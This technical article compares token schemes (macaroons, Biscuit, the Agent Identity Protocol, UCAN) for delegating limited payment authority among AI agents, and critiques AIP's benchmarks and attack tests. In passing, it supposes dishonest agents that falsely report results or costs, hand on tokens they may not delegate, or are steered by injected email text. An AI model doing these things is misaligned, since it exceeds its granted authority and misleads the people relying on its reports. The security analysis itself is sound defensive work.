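Public-key signatures, which Biscuit tokens use, would remove the problem. Birgisson and colleagues outline a version of macaroons that uses them, but each delegation would need a new key pair. On an old processor, they measured 54 milliseconds to generate a 1024-bit RSA key pair, compared with 2.8 microseconds to compute an HMAC. Generating an elliptic-curve key pair now takes well under a millisecond, so speed is a weaker argument for HMAC than it was in 2014.

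Fly.io kept HMAC but limited which machines can verify signatures. The company runs customers' programs on thousands of servers worldwide and didn't want every server to be able to issue tokens. So any server can compare a macaroon's caveats with a request, but only a service called tkdb can use the root key to check the signature. In *Operationalizing Macaroons* (2025), Ptacek describes tkdb as about 5,000 lines of code running on isolated hardware in the United States, Europe and Australia. It stores one root key for each customer organization. Any component may ask it to verify a macaroon, but only a handful of machines may ask it to issue one.

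Calling tkdb for every request would be slow and would fail whenever the network did, so servers cache the macaroons that tkdb has confirmed. The hash chain also lets them check macaroons derived from the cached ones. A server that has confirmed B's macaroon has s₂, so it can check C's by computing HMAC(s₂, c₃) itself. More than 98% of Fly.io's checks never reach tkdb. An attacker who took over one of these servers could misuse the macaroons in its memory and derive narrower ones, but could not issue tokens for customers whose macaroons had never passed through it.

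This answers Prakash well for services inside one company. In March 2025, after about two years of use, Ptacek reported that nobody had needed to step in to fix the token system for more than a year. The answer is weaker across companies, because the invoice archive would still have to call P's verification service the first time it received a macaroon, much as an OAuth service calls S for introspection. B can narrow a macaroon offline, but only the holder of K can check it offline the first time.

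### Stolen macaroons

A macaroon is a bearer token. *Understanding macaroons*, part of the documentation for the dCache data storage system, notes that this makes macaroons easy to use but raises the risk from theft. Caveats limit what a thief can do. A thief who stole C's macaroon could make only one payment to Birch, and only before 16:10, but could do far more with Ana's API key.

B can also tie the macaroon to C by adding a caveat that requires each request to be signed with C's private key. Birgisson and colleagues describe such caveats, and slides by Madden (2024) list `cnf`, the standard JWT field for naming a key, among the OAuth fields that can serve as caveats.

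But this works well only for the last agent in a chain, because caveats accumulate. If c₁ required O's signature, every macaroon derived from O's would require it too, and C would need O to sign its payment request. To delegate without having to sign later requests, O and B must therefore hold unbound macaroons. These are more valuable to steal, since O's allows up to €5,000 a payment and B's up to €500.

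Fly.io protects its users' tokens with third-party caveats. The main macaroon lists permissions and works only with a discharge from Fly.io's login service, which requires the user to authenticate. Someone who steals only the main macaroon can't use it, and Ptacek considers it almost safe to email. The discharge is more dangerous to expose, but users rarely have a reason to send it to anyone.

Programs that run unattended can't log in this way. For them, tkdb checks for a valid discharge, then uses its root keys to strip the login caveat and usually the expiry time from the token. The program that receives the resulting token can add another caveat that locks it to a particular machine. An attacker who took over one of Fly.io's physical servers would get only the tokens used on that server.

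Fly.io also uses caveats to restrict its own software. Its orchestrator, which runs on every server, must read a customer's stored passwords when it starts that customer's program. The orchestrator's macaroon has a third-party caveat that tkdb discharges only if given proof of permission for that customer's organization. A server that has never run that customer's program should not have this proof.

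### Nobody signs a caveat

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of identity and authorization among agents, calls macaroons and Biscuit "a natural fit for delegation chains" because holders can narrow them but not widen them. Macaroons are less suited to accountability. P receives c₁, c₂ and c₃ as a list and can confirm that nobody has removed or altered any of them, but it can't tell that O wrote c₂ and B wrote c₃. B could have written both after obtaining O's macaroon, and the signature would be equally valid.

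In the mailing-list thread *A project using Macaroons*, one developer describes a partial remedy, a "comment/blame" caveat that is always true and exists only for the log. O might add "granted to B by O". This would help honest agents trace a mistake, but any holder can write any name, so the caveat proves nothing in a dispute. A discharge is better evidence because it shows that a particular service took part. If V recorded the SVID of each caller, investigators could link C's payment to a program at `books.example`, but they still couldn't prove that O had chosen B.

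Caveats also have no standard vocabulary. B has to know that P calls the recipient `payee` and not `supplier`, or P will refuse its macaroon. Ptacek writes that Fly.io avoided the existing public implementation because it treats caveats as untyped blocks of text. Madden also cites the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons. Two companies with a contract could agree on a vocabulary, but an agent that meets P for the first time would have to look it up.

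### Withdrawing B's authority

Fly.io revokes macaroons by identifier. Each macaroon starts with a random number, and tkdb keeps a list of revoked numbers. Adding a number to the list revokes the original macaroon and everything derived from it. Servers that cache verified macaroons poll tkdb for changes to the list, and they discard the whole cache if they lose contact for too long. Revocation is routine because Fly.io may revoke a token whenever a user logs out.

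This would be too broad for Ana, because the macaroons of O, B and C share an identifier, so cancelling it at 15:30 would also stop O. P could avoid stopping O if O had labelled its grant with a caveat such as `grant = b-17`. Neither B nor C could remove the label, so P could keep a list of withdrawn labels and refuse any macaroon that contains one.

O could also add a third-party caveat that requires a recent discharge from a revocation service, confirming that Ana has not withdrawn B's grant. B's forty payers would all inherit the same ticket, so B could fetch one discharge a minute and share it among them.

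| Method | Who loses access | Latest time C can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for expiry | C | 16:10 |
| Cancel the identifier | O, B and C | 15:30, or P's next update if it caches |
| List the label `b-17` as withdrawn | B and C | 15:30 |
| Require discharges that last one minute | B and C | 15:31 |

Labels seem best for the payment task, because P already keeps its own records. Discharges suit cases where a service other than P decides whether to revoke, but then C can't work while that service is down.

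### Macaroons in proposals for AI agents

Fly.io's customers rarely narrow their own tokens, although the company built the system partly so that they could. Its internal software narrows tokens much more often. This is mildly encouraging for agents, since they are also software, but Fly.io's engineers wrote the code that decides when to narrow a token. An agent that chooses its own steps would have to make that decision correctly for tasks nobody had planned.

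*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) presents a broad framework for how agents should assign tasks. As an illustration, it suggests Delegation Capability Tokens based on macaroons or Biscuit, but it reports no implementation. The framework also sets out what permissions between agents should do, and macaroons meet some of those requirements better than others.

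- An agent that delegates must pass on only the permissions the subtask needs. A macaroon makes this possible but does not force it, since B could simply give C its own macaroon.
- Some agents should need an outside verifier's approval before they delegate. O could approximate this with a third-party caveat under which the verifier must approve each agent that presents the token.
- If an agent's reputation drops suddenly, its active tokens should stop working along the whole chain. A service that issues one-minute discharges could do this by refusing to issue more.

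CAPMAS (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) chooses permissions by selecting scopes based on their meaning, then issues macaroons. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that these two steps offer different assurances. Selecting the scopes may depend on a model's judgement, whereas cryptography prevents later agents from adding to them.

If the selection of permissions leaves out one that the task needs, as El Helou and colleagues' method often did on three-tool tasks, no agent in the chain can add it, and someone must go back to the issuer. If the selection grants too much, every agent can use the extra permissions until one of them adds a caveat.

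Even perfectly chosen permissions cannot prevent all harm. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for agent permissions that also uses caveats, includes a proof that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to an authorized recipient that outsiders can see. If C may email Birch about invoice 118, a caveat that names Birch as the only recipient will not stop C from including Ana's other invoices.

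## Biscuit tokens and the Agent Identity Protocol

Biscuit, like a macaroon, is a token that any holder can narrow offline, but it uses public-key signatures instead of a shared secret. *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (Clever Cloud, 2021) cites the forgery risk from sharing a macaroon's secret key as one reason for the design. With Biscuit, Ana's company keeps one private key to itself. P, the invoice archive and any other service can check tokens with the matching public key but cannot forge them.

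### A chain of signing keys

A Biscuit token is a list of blocks. Under Biscuit's specification, whoever holds the root private key, sk₀, signs the first block, and each block names the public key that must verify the next one. To create O's token, Ana's company writes O's limits as data₀, generates a fresh key pair (pk₁, sk₁) and computes

sig₀ = Sign(sk₀, data₀ ‖ alg₁ ‖ pk₁)

where alg₁ identifies the new key's signature algorithm. O receives data₀, pk₁, sig₀ and the private key sk₁. To make a token for B, O writes B's limits as data₁, generates another pair (pk₂, sk₂) and computes

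sig₁ = Sign(sk₁, data₁ ‖ alg₂ ‖ pk₂)

O then sends B both blocks along with sk₂, but not sk₁. B repeats the process for C, whose token has three blocks and the private key sk₃.

P checks C's token in three steps:

1. It verifies sig₀ with the root public key, pk₀, which it already has.
2. It verifies sig₁ with pk₁ from the first block, and sig₂ with pk₂ from the second.
3. It confirms that sk₃ and pk₃ belong together.

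C can't remove its own limits by presenting only the first two blocks, because a token that ends there must come with sk₂, which B kept. As with macaroons, this protection fails if C finds B's complete token in a log.

B can also seal C's token by replacing sk₃ with a signature, made with sk₃, over the last block and that block's signature. P can verify the new signature with pk₃, but nobody who receives the token can add a block to it. Sealing therefore suits the last agent in a chain, although that agent could still hand its token unchanged to another program. If O sealed B's token, B could delegate to C only by sharing all of its authority, which is the problem Bucci and colleagues describe with bans on delegation.

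The Eclipse Foundation now hosts Biscuit and lists it as an incubating project on its *Eclipse Biscuit* page. Version 3.3 of the format added a second signature algorithm, P-256, according to divarvel's *biscuit-auth 6.0.0 release plan*. The Rust library, Biscuit's main implementation, uses a newer signature format for third-party blocks and for blocks that need version 3.3.

### Limits written in Datalog

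Biscuit blocks contain statements in Datalog, a language for stating facts and deriving others from them. For example:

```
supplier("118", "Birch");
approved("Birch");
payable($i) <- supplier($i, $s), approved($s);
```

The first two lines are facts, and the third is a rule that makes an invoice payable if its supplier is approved. Names that begin with a dollar sign are variables. The engine finds that `$i` = 118 and `$s` = Birch satisfy both conditions, so it adds the fact `payable("118")`. It keeps applying the rules until they produce no new facts.

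A check is a query that must find at least one match. P allows a request only if every check in every block succeeds and one of P's own `allow` policies then matches. P therefore refuses by default, which is safer than macaroons' default of permitting whatever their caveats do not exclude.

C's token could contain these three blocks. Amounts are in cents because Biscuit has integers but no fractions.

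```
// Block 0, from Ana's company to O
user("ana");
right("read");
right("pay");
check if operation("read") or amount($a), $a <= 500000;
check if time($t), $t < 2026-12-04T18:00:00Z;

// Block 1, from O to B
check if payee("Birch");
check if operation("read") or amount($a), $a <= 50000;
check if time($t), $t < 2026-12-04T17:00:00Z;

// Block 2, from B to C
check if operation("pay"), invoice("118");
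check if amount($a), $a <= 42000;
check if time($t), $t < 2026-12-04T16:10:00Z;
```

A comma means "and". Reading an invoice involves no amount, so the first two blocks treat reads as a separate alternative. When C asks to pay at 15:20, P adds facts about the request and its own policy:

```
operation("pay");
invoice("118");
payee("Birch");
amount(42000);
time(2026-12-04T15:20:00Z);
allow if operation($op), right($op);
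```

All eight checks succeed, and the policy matches `right("pay")` in block 0. A request for €4,200 would fail the amount checks in blocks 1 and 2. As with macaroons, P must still check for earlier payments and keep any running total itself.

Agents should take care when they build checks from outside text. Suppose B pasted the invoice number from an email into the first check of block 2, and the sender had written it as `118") or invoice("119`. The check would also accept invoice 119. C would still have no more authority than B, but more than B intended. *Working with datalog*, the guide to Biscuit's Python library, shows how to pass such values as separate parameters so that the library treats them as plain text.

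### Why a later block cannot widen a token

Later blocks can contain facts as well as checks, so B could write `right("refund")` into block 2. By default this has no effect, because P's policies and checks use only facts from P or block 0. A check in a later block can also use facts from its own block, but not from any other later block.

B could try to get around this with a rule such as `right("refund") <- user("ana")`. Biscuit records which blocks contributed to each derived fact. The fact this rule derives depends on block 2 as well as block 0, so P's policy ignores it.

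C might instead add a fourth block with the false fact `amount(1)` to try to get a request for €4,200 past the limits, but the checks in blocks 0 to 2 cannot use that fact. B could put `amount(1)` into block 2, which would disable C's €420 limit, but the €500 limit in block 1 would still apply. So A(C) ⊆ A(B) holds even if B writes a careless or dishonest block.

A mistake in block 0 can still defeat the checks, because every check can use that block's facts. If Ana's company put `amount(1)` there, every check on the amount would pass for any payment. The stricter `check all` would prevent this, since it requires every matching amount to be within the limit.

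A block's author can also change the default with a `trusting` clause, which makes a check or rule accept facts from earlier blocks or from blocks signed with a particular key.

### Third-party blocks

With a third-party block, a service can add signed evidence to a token without seeing the token. Suppose O again wants to limit B's token to programs in approved trust domains, which V checks. O adds this line to block 1, with V's public key at the end:

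`check if approved_domain($d) trusting ed25519/…;`

C then needs a block from V:

1. C sends V the public key pk₃ from the end of its token and authenticates with its SVID.
2. V checks the SVID, writes the fact `approved_domain("books.example")`, and signs the fact together with pk₃. V can add a check of its own, such as an expiry time of 15:25.
3. C appends V's block to its token, using sk₃ as it would for any other block.
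4. P verifies V's signature with the key that O named.

O needs only V's public key for this, whereas in the macaroon version it shared a secret with V. Because V's signature covers pk₃, C can't move the block to a different token. But anyone who obtains C's finished token also gets V's approval, so if P needs to verify that C is the sender, C still has to prove that it holds a key.

Older versions had a flaw in the first step. To save space, Biscuit keeps the keys in `trusting` clauses in a numbered list, and C's request used to include that list. Miggo's *CVE-2024-41949* explains that a malicious holder could forge the list and trick V into signing a block that trusted the wrong key. The current specification requires the list in a request to be empty, and each third-party block has its own list.

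### Cancelling one block

Each block's signature also serves as its revocation identifier. Two blocks with the same text still get different identifiers because each includes a new random key.

When Ana withdraws B's authority at 15:30, her company can put sig₁ on a list of revoked identifiers. B's token contains sig₁, and so does every token derived from it, since no holder can remove block 1. P therefore refuses B, C and any other payers that B has started, while O's token, which contains only sig₀, keeps working. Listing sig₂ would stop only C. Macaroons allow this selective revocation only if somebody labelled the grant beforehand.

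Ana's company must know sig₁ to revoke it. P may have recorded sig₁ from an earlier request. But if B has not yet used its token, only O and B have seen the signature, so O should report each grant it makes. O must also stop delegating to B, because a new block would have a new signature that is not on the revocation list.

Biscuit does not define how services share revocation lists. If P checks a local list at every request, C loses access as soon as that list changes. The invoice archive would keep accepting B's token until it received the same update. Services can verify signatures without calling the issuer, but they still need the issuer to tell them about revocations.

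### From a token format to an agent protocol

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) specifies three things that Biscuit leaves open: how to name an agent, which facts to use and where to put the token in a request. Prakash published it in March 2026 as a paper and an IETF draft, and revised the draft in August as *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Prakash, 2026). The draft is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted. Three separate proposals have the same or similar names: Singla's *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (2026), Cao and Arango Gutierrez's *Agent Identity Protocol* (2026) and Fane's *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (2026).

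AIP has two kinds of identifier. A long-lived agent such as B can use a web name, `aip:web:books.example/agents/bookkeeper`, which points to a file of public keys on its company's website. A short-lived agent such as C can use `aip:key:ed25519:` followed by its own public key, so P does not need to look anything up.

Its tokens come in two formats:

| | Compact | Chained |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Signed JWT | Biscuit |
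| Delegation | One hop | Up to a limit in the first block, three hops by default |
| Standard limits | Tools, budget, expiry, depth | Tools, budget, expiry, depth |
| Size | 356 bytes | About 450 to 520 bytes before any delegation |

A holder cannot convert a compact token into a chained one, so O would need a chained token from the start. Each delegation block names the giver and receiver and includes a short explanation of the purpose.

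In MCP, the token goes in an HTTP header called `X-AIP-Token`. In A2A (Agent2Agent), Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents, the token accompanies the task, and the receiving agent checks that it is the agent named in the last delegation block. Other web services can receive the token in the usual `Authorization` header.

After the work, the agent can add a completion block with the outcome, a hash of the result and optionally the cost. By default this is the agent's own report, but the agent that delegated the work or an outside checker can sign a further block to confirm it. Prakash acknowledges that a dishonest agent could report a false result or cost. P's own ledger would be better evidence that C paid Birch. Completion blocks seem more useful for work that leaves no such record, like summarizing a contract.

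### Ana's limits do not fit well

Under the August draft's standard rules, B's block for C would look roughly like this:

```
delegator("aip:web:books.example/agents/bookkeeper");
delegate("aip:key:ed25519:…");
context("pay invoice 118");
budget_ceiling(42000);
check if tool($t), ["pay_invoice"].contains($t);
check if time($t), $t <= 2026-12-04T16:10:00Z;
```

This block doesn't restrict C to invoice 118, because the invoice number appears only in `context`, a note for people who read the log. AIP has optional profiles that allow more of Datalog, but they don't solve the problem. The draft allows P to add facts about only the tool, the time and the depth of the chain, so a check for `invoice("118")` would never match. Ana's company could define a separate tool name for each invoice, but the plain Biscuit token above is simpler and more precise.

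The budget is a more serious gap. P must confirm that no block raises the ceiling set by an earlier one, but none of the draft's seven verification steps compares C's ceiling with the payment it requests. C could request €4,200 and still pass verification. Prakash leaves control of spending to the platform that runs the agents and forbids implementers from presenting the ceiling check as a spending control. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes AIP's budget as a ceiling for each token, not a running balance. P would need its own rule before it could rely on the €420 ceiling.

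The March version stored the budget as a fact, and its templates tested it with a Datalog check that could fail in two ways. In the paper's worked example, the first block grants 500 cents and the orchestrator narrows this to 100. A check for at most 100 would find the 500 in the first block and reject a valid token. If the verifier supplied a small budget fact of its own, the check would pass whatever the limit was. The August draft describes both failures and replaces the check with a direct comparison of the ceilings.

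### Who wrote each block

According to both the paper and the August draft, each agent signs its delegation block with its own key. In an ordinary Biscuit, however, the key that signs a new block is temporary, and its private half is stored in the token. Anyone who obtains O's token can therefore append a block that names O, or any other agent, as the delegator.

B could prove that it wrote block 2 by adding an external signature, as V does for a third-party block. AIP's standard encoding does not require one, and without it the names in the chain are unverified claims, like the comments some developers put in macaroons. AIP also has the parent agent generate the key pair for a short-lived agent, so B would know C's private key and could sign as C.

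The August draft is clearer about how far the protocol proves identity. It classes AIP tokens as bearer credentials and tells implementers not to claim that checking a token authenticates its sender. To authenticate the sender, C needs mutual TLS, an HTTP message signature or a Workload Proof Token. The draft also allows the key that signs the first block to be backed by a SPIFFE identity.

The paper overstates how well signatures protect the files that publish agents' keys. Each file carries a signature that can be checked with a key in the same file. Prakash argues that this reveals a forged file even if an attacker has taken over the website, but the attacker could publish a new key and sign the file with it. The signature exposes the forgery only to a service that has stored the old key.

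AIP relies mainly on tokens that last less than an hour and on withdrawing keys to revoke authority. If the issuer offers a service for checking whether keys have been revoked, the August draft requires P to use it and to refuse the token if the revocation information is too old. The draft leaves revocation of individual tokens to a later version, but P could already use Biscuit's revocation identifiers for chained AIP tokens, which are Biscuits.

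### How long verification takes

Prakash measured AIP on a laptop processor, an Apple M3 Max. To test the compact format, he created and verified tokens 1,000 times. Verification took 0.049 milliseconds on average in Rust and 0.189 in Python.

For the chained format he ran 100 trials at each depth from zero to five delegation blocks. C's token would have two.

| Delegation blocks | Size, Python | Size, Rust | Verification, Python | Verification, Rust |
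|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444 bytes | 520 bytes | 0.110 ms | 0.188 ms |
| 2 | 1,172 bytes | 1,316 bytes | 0.248 ms | 0.403 ms |
| 5 | 2,196 bytes | 2,448 bytes | 0.447 ms | 0.745 ms |

The reported growth of 340 to 380 bytes per block fits every block except the first, which added 388 bytes in Python and 420 in Rust. Python was faster than Rust here, which is odd because Biscuit's README describes the Python library as built on the Rust one. Prakash attributes the difference to more thorough Datalog evaluation in the Rust version, which would mean the two columns measure somewhat different work.

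The overall scale is credible. In the Biscuit project's benchmarks, reported in CodSpeed's *Signature payload format v1*, a test that verifies a five-block token took 1.2 milliseconds, and checking the signatures alone took about 1 millisecond.

Prakash then made 100 real MCP calls over HTTP in each of three conditions, with the client and server on the same machine. A call took 0.301 milliseconds on average without authentication, 0.523 with compact tokens and 0.481 with chained ones. These figures exclude delays between data centres. A service without a copy of the issuer's public key would also have to fetch it, which would probably take longer over the internet than all the cryptography.

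In the last speed test, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash language model, an orchestrator delegated a task to a specialist. Over ten runs, creating, extending and verifying the token took 2.35 milliseconds out of a mean total of 2,749, or 0.086%. The percentage is so small mostly because the two model calls took 2.7 seconds. In a task that took 100 milliseconds in total, AIP would account for about 2% of the time. Prakash also gives a 99th-percentile overhead of 0.127%, but ten runs are too few to estimate a 99th percentile.

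These results are good evidence that P could verify C's token without a noticeable delay. They do not show that AIP is faster than token exchange, because Prakash did not test an OAuth server. He lists that comparison as future work.

### The 600 attacks

For the security test, Prakash chose six attacks and ran each 100 times against AIP, against a system that checked nothing, and against ordinary signed JWTs.

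| Attack | AIP | Ordinary JWT |
|---|---|---|
| Use a tool outside the grant | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegate further than the depth limit allows | Rejected | Accepted |
| Present an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Present a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegate without stating a purpose | Rejected | Accepted |
| Change a character in the token | Rejected | Rejected |

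AIP rejected all 600 attempts, and the system without checks accepted all of them. But repeating the same attack on the same code gives little evidence about other attacks, so this is closer to six tests than 600. Each of the six attacks violates a rule that Prakash had written into AIP, and the results confirm that his software enforces those rules.

The two attacks that only the chained format caught are weak evidence that it is more secure. Prakash's ordinary JWTs missed them because they had no field for depth or purpose. A service could add both as claims and check them, and AIP's compact format is itself a JWT with a depth limit. A dishonest agent can also get around both rules. It can give its token to another program without adding a block, even if it may not delegate, and it can state a purpose as vague as "work".

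None of the six attacks involved a stolen token that was still valid, a takeover of the website that publishes an agent's keys, or an email that persuades an agent to misuse authority it was granted. Prakash acknowledges in the threat model that the tokens alone do not stop a thief from replaying one before it expires, or an agent from misusing its authority.

In a separate test, both implementations rejected all 100 attempts to widen a grant by adding tools, raising the budget or extending the expiry time. The test did not reveal the faulty budget check, because a check that also rejects valid tokens would still score 100%. It should have included many valid chains with smaller budgets.

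The August draft also corrects the paper's treatment of narrowing as a cryptographic guarantee. According to the draft, signatures prove only the order and integrity of the blocks. Datalog still enforces narrowing for tools, because every block's checks must pass. Budget ceilings are facts rather than checks, so P has to compare them itself.

### The seven-criterion table

Prakash also includes a table scoring eleven approaches on seven criteria, and only AIP met them all. Biscuit met four, which AIP gets from it: public-key verification, narrowing by the holder, an expressive policy language and no need for heavy infrastructure. No other approach fully met the remaining three, which are support for several protocols, records of outcomes and provision for short-lived agents. These three closely match what Prakash added to Biscuit. The table omits two features that AIP lacks, proof of possession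 and revocation of a single token, so it works better as a list of AIP's features than as a ranking.

Several of the paper's criticisms of rival schemes are wrong or out of date:

| Scheme | Criticism | Current specification |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Token exchange keeps no record of the chain | RFC 8693 permits an optional record in nested `act` claims |
| Macaroons | Caveats cannot express time or budget limits | Caveats can limit both, as in Ana's payment |
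| Transaction tokens | No rules for narrowing scope | The July 2026 draft forbids a wider scope than that of the original token |
| AIMS | Its authorization section reads "TODO Security" | Version 03 bases authorization on OAuth |

*HDP* (2026), a proposal for recording human approval of agents' tasks, also notes that RFC 8693 supports nested claims. Prakash's August draft now mentions the `act` claim but still repeats the figure of 2,000 MCP servers without authentication. The paper's objection that Biscuit lacks a common vocabulary is valid, because two companies using plain Biscuit would have to agree on every fact name.

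The August draft includes a more useful comparison, because it assesses AIP against nine requirements that Reece, rather than Prakash, had set out for delegation between organisations. The judgements are still Prakash's own. He finds that AIP meets seven of the requirements, some conditionally, and fails the two on proof of possession and on checking what the principal is personally entitled to do.

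Nobody outside the project seems to have published a test of AIP. *InterSAGE* (2026), which presents a competing protocol, criticizes AIP for requiring every verifier to run a Datalog engine and proposes comparing sets of permissions instead. The engine creates some risk because an attacker could submit a token with rules that take a long time to evaluate. AIP's simplest profile avoids this by allowing only fixed templates, and its most flexible profile stops evaluation after 1,000 iterations.

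Developers can already try the software. The package page for AIP's *Verifiable cryptographic identity and delegation for AI agents across MCP and A2A* lists a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that signs outgoing MCP calls. The plugin uses compact tokens, so it covers only one hop and not a chain like the one from Ana to C.

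## UCAN: delegation rooted in the resource owner's key

Anyone who copies an ordinary Biscuit token can use it, and any holder can write another agent's name into a new block. User Controlled Authorization Networks (UCAN) prevent both by giving every agent its own key. To delegate, the giver signs a statement that names the receiver's key, and only the receiver can use that delegation or pass it on. The resource owner signs the first delegation, so the chain needs no authorization server.

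*User Controlled Authorization Network (UCAN) Specification* (Gozalishvili, Holmgren and colleagues, 2021), now at release candidate 1.0.0-rc.1, describes UCAN's overall design. According to UCAN's guide for library authors, version 1.0 replaces JWTs with a binary format, adds a policy language and moves delegation, invocation and revocation into separate specifications.

### Names made from keys

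UCAN names each party by a decentralized identifier (DID), a standard format for names that people and programs can create for themselves. The simplest kind is `did:key:` followed by an encoded public key, so P can read the key straight from the name. Other kinds require a lookup, such as `did:web:books.example`, which points to a file of keys on that company's website. UCAN software must support `did:key`, and the other kinds are optional.

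P only needs to know in advance which key is Ana's, because the signed chain contains the keys of O, B and C. It can therefore check C's authority even if the two companies have never federated. The chain does not tell P which company runs C, or whether C is a person or a program. For that reason, *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a report for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, rates UCAN's accountability as only partial.

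A `did:key` name cannot be kept when its key is replaced. If somebody stole Ana's key, P would have to record a new key for her, and she would have to sign her grants again.

### Three delegations and an invocation

For the payment, Ana, O and B each sign one delegation for the command `/invoice/pay`:

| Delegation | From and to | Policy | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | Ana to O | Amount ≤ €5,000 | 18:00 |
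| d₂ | O to B | Payee is Birch, amount ≤ €500 | 17:00 |
| d₃ | B to C | Invoice is 118, amount ≤ €420 | 16:10 |

The main fields of d₃ are below, with shortened keys and the amount in cents. The subject, `sub`, is the party whose authority the chain passes on, and it stays the same at every step.

```json
{
  "iss": "did:key:…B",
  "aud": "did:key:…C",
  "sub": "did:key:…Ana",
  "cmd": "/invoice/pay",
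  "pol": [["==", ".invoice", "118"], ["<=", ".amount", 42000]],
  "nonce": "(random bytes)",
  "exp": 1796400600
}
```

A delegation only grants authority. To use it, C signs a separate message called an invocation and sends it to P:

```json
{
  "iss": "did:key:…C",
  "aud": "did:key:…P",
  "sub": "did:key:…Ana",
  "cmd": "/invoice/pay",
  "args": { "invoice": "118", "payee": "Birch", "amount": 42000 },
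  "prf": ["(hash of d₁)", "(hash of d₂)", "(hash of d₃)"],
  "nonce": "(random bytes)",
  "exp": 1796397780
}
```

This invocation expires at 15:23, three minutes after C sends it. Its `prf` field lists the hashes of the delegations that prove C's authority, starting with Ana's. In the current version, delegations don't refer to earlier ones. C can send the delegations with the invocation, or P can find them in its own store or fetch them by hash. If B starts forty payers, P can check d₁ and d₂ once and cache the result.

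P then makes these checks:

1. It finds all three delegations, and refuses the request if one is missing.
2. It verifies the signatures of Ana, O and B on the delegations and C's on the invocation.
3. It confirms that Ana, the subject, signed d₁, that the receiver of each delegation signed the next, and that C signed the invocation.
4. It compares the command and the arguments with all three delegations.
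5. It checks that neither the invocation nor any delegation has expired.
6. It looks for the three hashes in its store of revocations.
7. It checks that the invocation is addressed to P and that it has not received the same one before.
8. It confirms from its own records that Ana may pay invoice 118 and that nobody has paid it yet.

The last check is still necessary because C could sign a second invocation with a new nonce, which P would treat as a new request.

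As with macaroons, a request must satisfy every limit in the chain, so A(C) ⊆ A(B) whatever B writes in d₃. P never has to work out whether one policy is narrower than another, whereas S must do so with OAuth's `authorization_details`.

UCAN's invocation specification contradicts itself about who may carry out the command. One passage lets `aud` name a service other than the subject, as in the example, while another requires the two to match. Ana's company could avoid the problem by making P the subject. P would then sign a first delegation to Ana, and the chain would have four links. Gozalishvili and colleagues recommend letting the resource carry out its own commands where possible. With P as the subject, P would also not need to establish separately that the subject controls the resource.

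With macaroons and Biscuit, C could escape its limits by finding B's token in a log, but in UCAN a copy of d₂ is useless to C without B's private key. UCAN is vulnerable when B delegates to C. If an attacker intercepted that exchange and replaced C's key with their own, B would sign a valid grant to the attacker. B should therefore authenticate C before signing, for instance by checking its SVID.

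### What a policy can restrict

A command covers every command beneath it, so `/invoice` includes `/invoice/read` and `/invoice/pay`. Ana also wants O to read invoices, and each delegation holds just one command. Separate delegations for reading and paying are safer than a single one for `/invoice`, which would also cover `/invoice/refund` if P added refunds later. With a single delegation, the limit on the amount would also block O from reading invoices, because a read request has no amount and would fail the comparison.

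The policy language in UCAN's delegation specification provides numerical comparisons, text patterns, the logical operators `and`, `or` and `not`, and the list tests `all` and `any`. Selectors such as `.amount` pick out the argument to test. The language has no arithmetic, so it cannot express "a quarter of the balance".

A comparison with a missing argument evaluates to false. This is safe for a spending limit, but `not` reverses the result. A policy that uses `not` to exclude Oak as the payee would accept a request with no payee, so O is safer naming the payee it allows.

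Empty lists are another trap. Suppose O requires every payment to notify the company's accounts address:

`["any", ".notify", ["==", ".", "accounts@ana-co.example"]]`

The specification defines `any` as `or` applied to each item in a list, and it requires an `or` with no conditions to count as true. P would therefore accept a payment with an empty `notify` list, which notifies nobody.

Policies apply only to arguments, which C writes. "Payee is Birch" protects Ana only if P pays the payee named in the request, or checks that invoice 118 came from Birch. The specification suggests turning a condition such as the day of the week into an argument, which P must then check against its own clock.

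The broadest delegations leave the subject empty. UCAN calls this pattern Powerline, and it automatically passes on whatever the giver receives from anyone, now or later. It lets a person's phone and laptop share access without sharing a key. It would be dangerous for a bookkeeping agent with many customers, because if B signed such a delegation to C for the command `/`, C would get everything that every customer had delegated to B.

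### Withdrawing B's authority

At 15:30 Ana signs an invocation of the command `/ucan/revoke`, with the hash of d₂ as its argument. Once P has stored the revocation, it refuses every invocation that relies on d₂. This stops B, C and B's other payers, but O can carry on. As with Biscuit, Ana needs to know the hash, so O should report the grants it makes.

Under UCAN's revocation specification, anyone who signed a delegation in a chain may revoke that delegation or any later one. Ana or O can revoke d₂, and B can revoke d₃. Signers can also delegate this right, so Ana could let a monitoring program revoke d₂ while she is away. Zagidulin and Caballero write that holders can revoke their own UCANs, but the specification gives C no such right by default. If C's key leaked, B, O or Ana would have to revoke C's access.

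A revocation cancels one delegation and does not ban B's key. If O had signed two overlapping delegations to B, Ana would have to revoke both. A revocation is also permanent, so after a mistake O would have to sign a new delegation with a different nonce. P can delete the notice once d₂ has expired.

UCAN doesn't specify how to deliver the notice. Ana can send it to P and wait for confirmation, in which case C loses access within moments of 15:30. Services can also pass notices to each other, but there is no guarantee of when each one will arrive.

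If the notice never reaches P, C can pay until 16:10, and B can pay or start new payers until 17:00. UCAN is designed to keep working when parts of a network cannot reach each other, so P does not refuse a request just because revocation data is missing. In the specification, revocation is "the last line of defense against abuse", and short expiry times are preferred. Ana and P belong to the same company, so sending the notice directly should be reliable enough here. For a shared file with copies on many machines, the delay could be much longer.

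### Three criticisms

In the AIP paper, Prakash objects that UCAN's use of DIDs makes it depend on blockchains. This is wrong for the current version, because the one DID method it requires, `did:key`, needs no lookup. It was also wrong for the earlier JWT-based specification by Zelenka, Holmgren and colleagues, which had the same requirement. Some optional DID methods do use a blockchain, and a company that chose one would depend on it. Prakash is right, though, that a self-asserted key gives nobody a reason to trust it. P still has to learn by some other means that Ana's key belongs to Ana.

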